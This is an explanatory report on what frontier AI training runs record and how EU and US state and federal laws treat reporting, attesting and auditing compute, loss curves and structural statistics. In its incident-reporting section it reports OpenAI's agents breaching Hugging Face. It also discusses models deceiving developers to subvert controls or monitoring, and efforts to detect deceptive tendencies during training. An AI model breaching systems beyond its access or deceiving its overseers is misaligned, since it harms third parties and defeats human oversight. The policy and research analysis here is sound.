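# Reporting the dynamics of AI training runs to regulators and third-party auditors

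## What a training run records and who might ask to see it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the best performance of its time. The company that builds it, called its developer, does so in a training run, which is one continuous process that uses large amounts of data to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. For a language model, the first and usually longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then turns it into a usable system. The process leaves records of how much computing it took and how the model's error fell, along with copies of the weights saved during training. Some governments now require developers to report a few of these facts, and outside auditors have begun to ask for more.

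### One run, step by step

Frontier AI companies rarely publish their training logs, so the best view of a large run comes from an open one. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released the training logs, data and intermediate weights for all six language models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest has about 375 billion weights, and its pretraining repeated the same step 450,000 times.

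Each step begins with a batch. The training program draws 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens (words or fragments of words), about 34 million tokens in all. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the program compares these predictions with the text. The loss is the average error:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

where N is the number of predictions. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 every time would have a loss of 0. The exponential of the loss, e^L, is the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. *Manacá-1B* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, gives a sense of the range. Its training loss started at 11.41, a perplexity of about 90,000, which is close to blind guessing. On held-out text, which the model does not train on,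 the loss came down to 2.07, a perplexity of about 8.

Next the program computes the gradient, which has one number per weight showing how fast, and in which direction, the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The gradient's overall size is called its norm. When the norm exceeds a limit (1.0 in the K2 run), the program scales the gradient down, which engineers call clipping. An optimizer then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the program moves on to the next batch.

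The K2 program also wrote a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from which training could resume, about every 250 steps. Checkpoints are very large, so the team deleted most of the older ones and usually kept one for every 5,000 steps. A monitor checked the recent loss every 30 minutes. If the loss was above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and above 1.2 for at least one of them, the monitor sent the run back to an earlier checkpoint.

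Returning to earlier checkpoints complicates any report of a training run. The 375-billion-weight run went back further than its latest checkpoint forty times, once by 4,217 steps, which discarded about 141 billion tokens of training. The K2 Team therefore distinguish the accepted history, which leads to the finished weights, from the erased branches. They counted 267 loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss) in the first of the run's two phases, 184 of them on erased branches. A developer that handed over only the accepted history would make the run look much more stable than it was. It would also understate the computing it had used, unless it counted the discarded steps separately.

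### Totals, curves and structural statistics

Training dynamics means how measured quantities change during a run. Three kinds of records are relevant. Totals are single numbers for the whole run, such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP) and the count of tokens. Curves, such as the loss curve, track one quantity from step to step. Structural statistics describe the model's internal organisation or how its loss varies with the weights (the loss landscape).

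| Record | Kind | Does it exist anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, tokens, chip-hours | Total | Yes, in the training program's and the cluster's own logs |
| Training loss at each step | Curve | Yes |
| Gradient norm | Curve | Yes, wherever the program clips gradients |
| Loss on held-out text | Curve | Usually, at the price of regular test passes |
| Gradient and weight sizes for each layer | Curve | Only if the developer chooses to log them |
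| Checkpoints | Raw material for later measurement | Yes, but developers delete many of them |
| Structural statistics | Structural | No: someone must compute them from the weights |

A total is the easiest figure to compare with a legal threshold, but it carries the least information about how the run went. Curves carry more, but summaries of them can easily mislead. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), on the training of a 120-billion-weight model, contains four figures that could be reported as the final loss: 1.790 at the step of the released checkpoint, 1.780 averaged over the last hundred steps before it, 1.862 where the log ends, and 1.520 at the single best step. All four are accurate, so a developer could choose whichever suited its case. In the K2 run, the loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the first phase and 0.98 at the end of the second, eight trillion tokens later. The loss was higher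 because the team had changed the mix of data, not because the model had got worse, so the two figures measure different things. The team then averaged the weights of four late checkpoints and continued from there, so the model they took forward doesn't correspond to any point on the loss curve.

Developers keep curves mainly to tell whether a run is healthy. *K2-V2* (2025), on the K2 Team's previous model, names three signals to watch: loss spikes, gradient norms and the overall size of the weights. *Summer-22B* (2026), on a video model, describes logging the gradients, weights and updates of every layer and comparing them with a range that theory predicts. Such measurements can warn of an unstable run, though perhaps only shortly beforehand. In *K2-Horizon*, the gradient norm carried information about a coming spike only in the ten steps before it. None of these measurements shows what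 the model has learned to do.

Structural statistics come closer to that, and computing them requires the checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses 32 checkpoints per model to follow how the final layer of several open models, which turns internal states into predictions, took shape during pretraining. For the Pythia models, 20 of those checkpoints come from the first 10,000 of 143,000 steps. A developer that kept one checkpoint every 5,000 steps would have two from the same stretch. Others can therefore measure a run's structure afterwards only if the developer decided, before or during the run, to store the checkpoints they need.

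### The case for watching a model develop

The loss can fall smoothly while the model changes abruptly inside. The best-known example is the formation of induction heads, small mechanisms that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues of 34 transformers, the standard design for language models. Every model with more than one layer changed suddenly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. As induction heads formed, the benefit the model drew from earlier text in the same passage rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of the loss. A stretch of training between two such detectable changes is called a developmental stage. Researchers disagree about how many abilities appear this way. Some attribute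 the apparent jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, while others have found jumps under continuous measures too.

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a research agenda for AI safety. The agenda is modelled on embryology, because biologists understand an organism partly by following how it forms, and the same might hold for a network. It aimed to detect when a network's structure changes, trace the change to particular weights, and work out how it fits into the rest of the network, so that evaluators would know when and where to look. In the best case, a developer could stop a run or intervene in it while a dangerous capability or a tendency to deceive was forming, instead of testing for it in the finished model. Sudden changes also matter because observers can't predict them by extrapolating from what they have already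 seen, as they can when a model changes gradually. The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that links such changes to the geometry of the loss landscape. The main measure of that geometry is the local learning coefficient. A follow-up post, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* (2024), describes discrete stages of training that researchers found from the geometry.

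*Towards Developmental Interpretability* lists several ways its agenda could fail. Sudden changes might account for too little of what a model learns, or happen so often that nobody could sort them. They might involve most of the network at once, or be too isolated from one another to add up to an understanding of the whole. The first two would be the most damaging for a reporting scheme, because a regulator would receive either a list that missed most of what mattered or one too long to use. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who later reviewed the post, also pointed out that the theory describes an ideal statistical learner, and that its relation to the step-by-step procedure developers use remains to be worked out.

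### Publishing a figure, signing for it, having it checked

A developer that has a figure worth reporting can disclose it, which means making it known. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, examined the documentation of 41 releases of models with downloadable weights, and only two met their criterion for reporting the compute of the final training run. Others gave chip-hours or a budget without enough detail on the method or the training stage. Disclosure also doesn't reliably increase from one release to the next. Across 24 comparisons of consecutive releases, the later release scored lower in 11 and higher in six.

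A developer can also attest to a figure, stating it formally in a document where a false statement carries legal liability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists "written representations", signed statements in which management confirms matters of fact, among the evidence an auditor may request. A securities filing is another such document. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 filing in which the AI company Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Liability gives a company a reason to word its statements carefully, but it doesn't give readers a way to check them. In this case, Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models, which nobody can confirm from logs.

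Engineers use "attestation" more narrowly. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses it to mean a digitally signed claim, tied to the exact contents of a file, about things like the data, code or settings behind a model. The signature establishes who made the claim and which file it concerns, but not whether the claim is true.

Verification means that someone other than the party making a claim confirms whether it is true, and Brundage and colleagues use a training compute figure as their example. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes, from the regulator's perspective, between monitoring, which provides an account of what happened, and verification, which provides evidence that the account is true. Most documentation duties do not require such evidence. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, argued that laws such as the EU's AI Act rely on trust in the provider, because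 a developer could give a false or partial account of its training and nobody would have a technical means of detecting it.

Hashing, an old technique that takes little compute, can help auditors detect changes to a training log. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file by a public formula, and any change to the file changes the string. The common formula SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long file from its hash or construct a second file with the same hash. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment. If a developer publishes the hash of its loss log in March and shows the log to an auditor in June, the auditor can recompute the hash to check that the log hasn't been edited since March. (If the content is short enough to guess, such as a single loss figure, the developer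 adds random characters before hashing.) The commitment does not show that the log was accurate in March. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to narrow that gap by committing to every update as it happens and replaying a random sample, which is one approach to a checkable training transcript.

### Three audiences

The public is the least able to use a figure published on its own. Readers can judge whether a compute total is plausible by comparing it with other published totals, but they can't do the same with a loss value from undisclosed data. Outsiders can recompute figures only when a developer releases as much as the K2 Team did, and developers of commercial frontier models have obvious reasons not to.

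A regulator, the public authority that oversees the developer, can compare a reported figure with a legal threshold, demand supporting documents where it has the power to, and penalise false statements. Its main limitation may be a lack of expertise. Brundage and colleagues argue against relying entirely on governments for the technical skill, capacity and speed that checking requires, and would give much of the work to independent auditors with access to private information. Such an auditor could check the compute a developer declared against the compute its machines logged, review the history of checkpoints and interview staff. Even a thorough auditor could miss a run that nobody mentioned. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming that a company has left out nothing material.

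The public also gets only a reduced version of what an auditor learns. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, extensive non-public data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still disagree with Anthropic. After seeing a private version of the company's risk report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public can read that judgement but cannot check much of the evidence behind it.

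A compute total, a loss curve and a set of structural statistics differ in the resources needed to produce them, how much they reveal to competitors and how fully anyone can check them. Each needs a separate decision about whether it is worth reporting, to whom, and with what proof.

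## What frontier-model laws require developers to report about training

No frontier-AI law is known to require a loss curve, and the European, Californian and New York texts do not mention structural monitoring. The EU requires a compute total and a written description of how the company trained the model. California and New York use compute only to decide which developers their laws cover. Those developers must produce documents about risk, but they can comply without publishing their compute figures. Several more broadly worded provisions could still cover loss curves and structural statistics, mostly as supporting evidence for something else the developer has to report.

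### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing well ahead, the notification can be due before the training run has finished. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on criteria that include its size, training data and results on capability benchmarks, but not its loss.

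The provider must also keep technical documentation and supply it on request to a national authority or the AI Office, the Commission's unit for such models. The contents, listed in Annex XI, include the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the data, the energy used, and the computing resources, along with training time and "other relevant details related to the training". That phrase is probably the broadest basis in any of these laws for requiring reports on training dynamics. A loss curve is plainly a detail of training, but the phrase comes at the end of an item about computing resources, so a provider could argue that it covers matters like hardware and not how well the run went. The annex also requires the provider to explain what the model "is designed to optimise for". For pretraining, that means naming the loss function, though not the value it reached.

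The Commission published the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can sign and follow it to show that they comply. Its model documentation form turns Annex XI into fields, including training time, the amount of computation and the main stages of training, but it has no field for loss.

The Code's safety and security chapter ties evaluations to points during training. Companies that sign it commit to running light evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they choose. The Code's examples of ways to define these points include elapsed time, training compute and "development stages", which are steps in the company's own process, such as the end of pretraining, and not the developmental stages that researchers detect inside a network. Since these are only examples, a company could decide to run an evaluation whenever a structural statistic changed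 sharply.

The chapter also requires each signatory to send the AI Office a report on its model, which must explain whether the model's development changes the wider picture of risk. One of the Code's examples is a scaling law (a formula that predicts loss from compute, data and model size) that suggests new ways of improving capabilities. A company would struggle to describe such a law without giving some loss values.

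The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model, using outside experts and access that may extend to source code. It can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a provider can be fined for giving incorrect or misleading information as well as for breaching a duty.

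The Commission could therefore demand a loss log if it had a reason connected with compliance. A structural statistic is harder to obtain this way, because most providers would have to compute it first, and a request for information is better suited to existing records. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, so it is uncertain how much the Commission could demand about a run whose model the company never released.

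### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, so the law can cover a company while its training run is still going. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

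Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report need only include a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions, none of which concerns training. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their own safety framework. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, every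 three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

Training dynamics could matter most in the safety framework that SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it takes account of industry best practice. SB 53 leaves the method to the developer, but failing to comply with one's own framework is a violation, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each one. If a developer wrote that it would pause a run for testing after any abrupt change in a structural statistic, that promise would become enforceable, so a cautious legal department will advise against making it. The fine applies only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones also have duties under the law.

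New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of California's definitions and documents, including the 10^26 threshold and the quarterly summaries, which go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with their names, addresses, main owners and contacts every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes. Filing late or leaving false information uncorrected can cost $1,000 a day.

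The RAISE Act differs most from SB 53 in the reporting requirements its new office can add. Section 1429 lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The examples are information after an incident, sharing plans and the transmission of frameworks, but the list is explicitly not exhaustive. The office could plausibly use this power to require loss curves or checkpoint records without new legislation. A developer might object that the power covers only information that serves the Act's purpose. The office would then need to explain what a loss curve shows about catastrophic risk, which would be difficult because loss alone doesn't reveal what a model has learned to do.

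Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised, which in practice makes them a national standard. The disclosure and whistleblower duties start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties a year later. Large developers will send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's emergency management agency (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). Like New York's law, the Act sets a separate penalty for repeat violations (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

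Illinois's annual audit requirement is new: neither California nor New York requires large developers to hire an independent third party to check their compliance every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results, but no training metrics. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what it promised in its documents, so the framework again determines which records matter. If a developer had promised an evaluation at every doubling of training compute, the auditor would need compute logs and a checkpoint history to confirm that the tests took place on time, but could complete the audit without training logs if the developer had promised only a test before release.

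### When an incident becomes reportable

All three states also require reports of "critical safety incidents". California allows 15 days from discovery. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. Illinois also sets a 72-hour limit. In California and New York, an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for initial reports ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

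Under SB 53, four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The fourth kind, and the only one that requires no actual harm, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and show materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's definition uses nearly the same wording.

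In 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, reports that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold. Kara does not contest their reading, but treats the result as a defect in the law. The law's text mostly supports the officials, because its definition excludes loss of control without an injury. Anyone arguing the opposite would have to rely on the deception clause and show that the agents had deceived OpenAI itself, not only a third party, that the test was not designed to elicit such behaviour, and that the episode revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing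 of the lessons with other developers.

A loss spike or an unexplained change in a model's structure is not an incident under any of these definitions. A model that deceived its developer during training might qualify, but California and New York define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model a third of the way through its run may not yet count as one. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Under such a rule, a training log would help show what had changed before an incident, but its contents alone would still not trigger a report.

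### Federal law: a lapsed order and three bills

The United States briefly required companies to report on training itself. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government about planned and ongoing training of powerful models, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and let officials send follow-up questions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect. Neither the order nor the proposed rule listed loss curves, but officials could have asked about a run while it was under way, which the state laws do not provide for.

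Three main AI bills were pending in Congress in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan led the version that reached the House in July. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte formally signing on, and the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) used the 10^26 threshold and added two tiers based on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer needed more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1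 billion in spending, while a "very large" developer needed more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Large developers would have had to commission an annual audit of compliance with their own frameworks. Very large developers would also have had licensed private verifiers judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

That July text offered a more direct way to include training dynamics in oversight than any state law. A company applying for a verifier's licence had to submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposed to use and explain how they would keep pace with changes in model development. A verifier could have included structural monitoring in its plan, and the government could have approved it. The bill also counted loss of control as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone was hurt, so an incident like the Hugging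 Face breach would have been much more likely to qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found a similar change in an earlier federal draft from June, which also did not require actual harm but left out deception.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verifiers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. It is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to set and follow limits on the growth of capabilities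 or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is clearly such an input, while a loss curve would be indirect evidence about the growth of capabilities and a structural statistic would be even less direct. The government's power to issue emergency orders halting development would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, a narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves. The executive branch has acted without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force is requiring frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The administration also runs its own system for testing models before release, but Conner (2026) noted in October,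 in *The Many Open Questions*, that it had not published the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers training records.

### Where a loss curve or a structural statistic would fit

The table shows how each provision applies to the two kinds of record. "Supporting" means a developer could submit the record as evidence but would not have to.

| Provision | Loss curve | Structural statistic | Reason |
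|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification at 10^25 FLOP | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | The threshold depends on compute alone |
| EU technical documentation (Annex XI) | Supporting; arguably required | Supporting | "Other relevant details" has no settled limit |
| EU request for additional information | Required if the Commission requests it for a compliance purpose | Same, but harder to demand if nobody has computed it | The power covers whatever the Commission needs to assess compliance |
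| EU Code of Practice, trigger points for evaluations | Supporting | Supporting | Companies choose their own trigger points |
| California and New York, 10^26 threshold | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | The threshold depends on compute alone |
| California and New York, basic transparency report | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | The contents concern the released product |
| California and New York, summaries of risk assessments | Supporting | Supporting | The developer chooses its evidence |
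| California and New York, safety framework | Required only if the framework promises it | Same | Developers must follow their own frameworks |
| State incident reports | Supporting | Supporting | Either could help explain a reportable event, but neither triggers a report |
| New York, section 1429 | Not required now; the office could add it | Same | The list of possible additions is open |
| Illinois annual audit, from 2028 | Supporting | Supporting | The audit tests compliance, so the framework decides what is relevant |
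| FRONTIER Act (July text), verifiers' plans | Supporting | Supporting | Applicants propose their own metrics |
| SAFE AI Act, limits on growth or inputs | Supporting | Weakly supporting | Compute and capability tests are more direct evidence |

The loss curve has an advantage in only a few rows, mostly because it already exists, and the laws' wording does little to favor it. Where the developer chooses the evidence, a structural statistic would be as admissible as a loss curve, but the developer would have to persuade the recipient that it was meaningful. For example, a risk summary in California could lawfully cite a change in the local learning coefficient today, but it would be unlikely to convince an official unless the developer connected the change to a tested capability or tendency.

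Using weak evidence carries some legal risk. California and New York prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that presented a smooth loss curve as proof that nothing dangerous had emerged could be making a misleading statement, even if every number on the curve was correct. Describing the curve as evidence that the run was stable would be better.

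### Whether to put metrics into law

A legislature that wanted these records could name a metric in the statute or leave the choice to a regulator, a standards body or the auditors. The first argument for naming it is comparability. In SB 53's findings, the legislature says that developers' voluntary reports are not consistent enough and calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". A duty to report "training loss" without a definition would not achieve that, because a developer could accurately report several different figures for the final loss from the same log. An exact definition would also make violations easier to prove.

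Many advocacy groups also distrust rules that companies write for themselves. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other organisations asked for binding safety standards set by the government, not AI companies, and for mandatory, independent audits. The letter leaves open whether the standards belong in statute or regulations, so it supports public control over the choice of metrics more than any particular metric.

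Opponents of fixed metrics point to how quickly AI changes. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He favours a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while late ones may leave the public exposed. It defends SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that later rules will need. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasons, and public bodies gain the means to check them.

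A law that leaves the choice of methods open still depends on someone developing them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposed federal framework because its evaluations, comparable reports and third-party audits rely on methodologies that do not yet exist. Letting verifiers choose the methods could also make results harder to compare, because two licensed verifiers might measure different things. Verifiers might also compete to be the easiest to satisfy, although the July FRONTIER text tried to limit this with minimum requirements for assessments and grounds for revoking licences.

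Some governments have begun building institutions that could make these choices. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two 2026 California laws. Under SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups on standards for verifiers. AB 1405 creates a registry and bars unregistered auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors. The EU has a more direct route because the AI Act lets the Commission amend Annex XI as technology changes, without new legislation.

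At present, the case against writing structural statistics into law is stronger than the case for it. Even compute, a much simpler quantity, is subject to revision. California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year from January 2027 and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who falls under it. A structural statistic would need at least the same regular review, and nobody has yet shown a regulator how to interpret one.

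Comparability matters more for loss, and a regulator could issue guidance on how to report loss without making it a test of safety. Lawmakers could also require developers to keep records first and decide later which metrics to calculate from them. GovAI recommends specifying what data developers must preserve. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, but not training logs or the checkpoints needed to calculate structural statistics.

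## Counting and reporting training compute

Engineers estimate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, either from the size of the model and its data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The two estimates come from different records, so an auditor can use one to check the other. Developers also have to choose what to include in the total, and some of those choices change it far more than measurement error does.

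### Two ways to count

The first method needs two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. To make a prediction, the program multiplies each weight by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per weight for every token. Computing the gradient takes about four more. The formula omits some smaller items, such as the comparisons the model makes between tokens, whose cost grows with the length of the passage. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only part of their weights for each token, and for these N must be the number in use. For a model that uses a tenth of its weights at a time, plugging in the full number would overstate the compute tenfold.

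Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's.

The second method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the most operations per second it could perform in theory. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, which is always well below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision. If utilisation was 40%, the cluster performed about 6.5 × 10^18 operations a second and needed about 68 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

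The 40% is an assumption, and the answer is very sensitive to it. The table shows how long the Llama run would take at different levels, and how much compute an auditor would infer from a log of 30 million chip-hours.

| Assumed utilisation | Days needed for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Compute inferred from 30 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 35% | 77 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 68 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
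| 50% | 54 | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| 100% (impossible in practice) | 27 | 1.07 × 10^26 |

The last row matters because the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, describes the hardware method as multiplying chip-days by peak operations and does not mention utilisation. By that method, 30 million chip-hours would put Llama 3.1 over California's threshold, although the run used far less compute. An overestimate like this would be a poor figure to publish, but it is harmless if it only decides which models need a closer count, which is roughly how the Forum suggests using hardware estimates.

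### Using one count to check the other

An auditor who has both sets of records can calculate utilisation instead of assuming it, by dividing the first count by the chips' theoretical maximum. In the Llama example, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP over 30 million chip-hours implies about 35%. Large runs typically achieve 30% to 50%, so the two records would be consistent.

Suppose instead that the developer had reported only half the tokens. The implied utilisation would fall to about 18%, and the auditor would want to know what the chips were doing the rest of the time. The explanation could be innocent: the cluster may have been badly configured, or the team may have gone back to earlier checkpoints many times, as the K2 Team did. Going back lowers the implied utilisation if the discarded work is included in the chip-hours but not in the token count. An implausibly high utilisation suggests that chips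 are missing from the log or that the peak speed is wrong. An H100 can run about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so an auditor who used the 16-bit figure for an 8-bit run could infer a utilisation of 80% when the real one was 40%.

An auditor can fairly easily confirm the parameter and token counts used to calculate training compute, by counting the weights in a checkpoint and multiplying the batch size in tokens by the number of steps. The largest K2 run used 34 million tokens a step for 450,000 steps, or about 15 trillion tokens.

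None of this would catch a developer that had understated tokens and chip-hours in the same proportion. To catch that, the auditor needs a record that the developer doesn't control. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Those companies therefore hold a second set of usage records. Google DeepMind is part of a company that owns its chips, so an auditor there would have to rely more on internal logs.

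### What belongs in the total

The Forum's brief would exclude two kinds of work that chips do from the compute count. One is recomputation. To save memory, a training program often discards intermediate results and calculates them again when it needs the gradient, which can add up to a third to the number of operations. Excluding this repeated work is sensible because it doesn't make the model more capable. Counting it would give two identical models different totals because one developer had less memory.

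The brief also excludes discarded versions and branches, on the ground that information from them is "not explicitly included in the final model". This is harder to defend, because a team that abandons a branch has usually learned something from it that shapes the next attempt. The exclusion also lets the developer decide, after the fact, which work was part of the run. The amounts may be small in practice. The K2 run's 4,217-step rollback, for example, was less than 1% of its steps. But a developer that restarted a run halfway through could leave out compute equal to half of what it reported. Since the chip logs already include the compute used for discarded work, the simplest solution is to report it on a separate line.

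The Forum's member companies would have to comply with the thresholds, and several of its principles reduce the reported total or the number of reports. That is a reason to examine each principle, but not to reject them all. A regulator has an interest in closing loopholes but also in not discouraging useful work. For instance, if filtering dangerous material out of the data or training a model to refuse harmful requests pushed a developer over a threshold, the developer would have a small reason to do less of that work.

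The EU uses a broader definition. Under the AI Act's recitals, cumulative training compute covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before release, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers follow that approach and accept either method of counting if the estimate is within 30%. The Forum's brief allows approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Assuming 40% utilisation when the true figure is 35% would overstate the compute by 14%, which is within the Commission's limit but over the Forum's.

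Synthetic data, which the Forum's brief does not address, matters most in reinforcement learning, where the model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the model trains on some of the results. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on one takes six. If the model trains on one in every ten tokens it generates, each training token takes 20 operations per weight to generate and six to train on. A developer that applied the usual formula to only the training tokens would report less than a quarter of the total compute.

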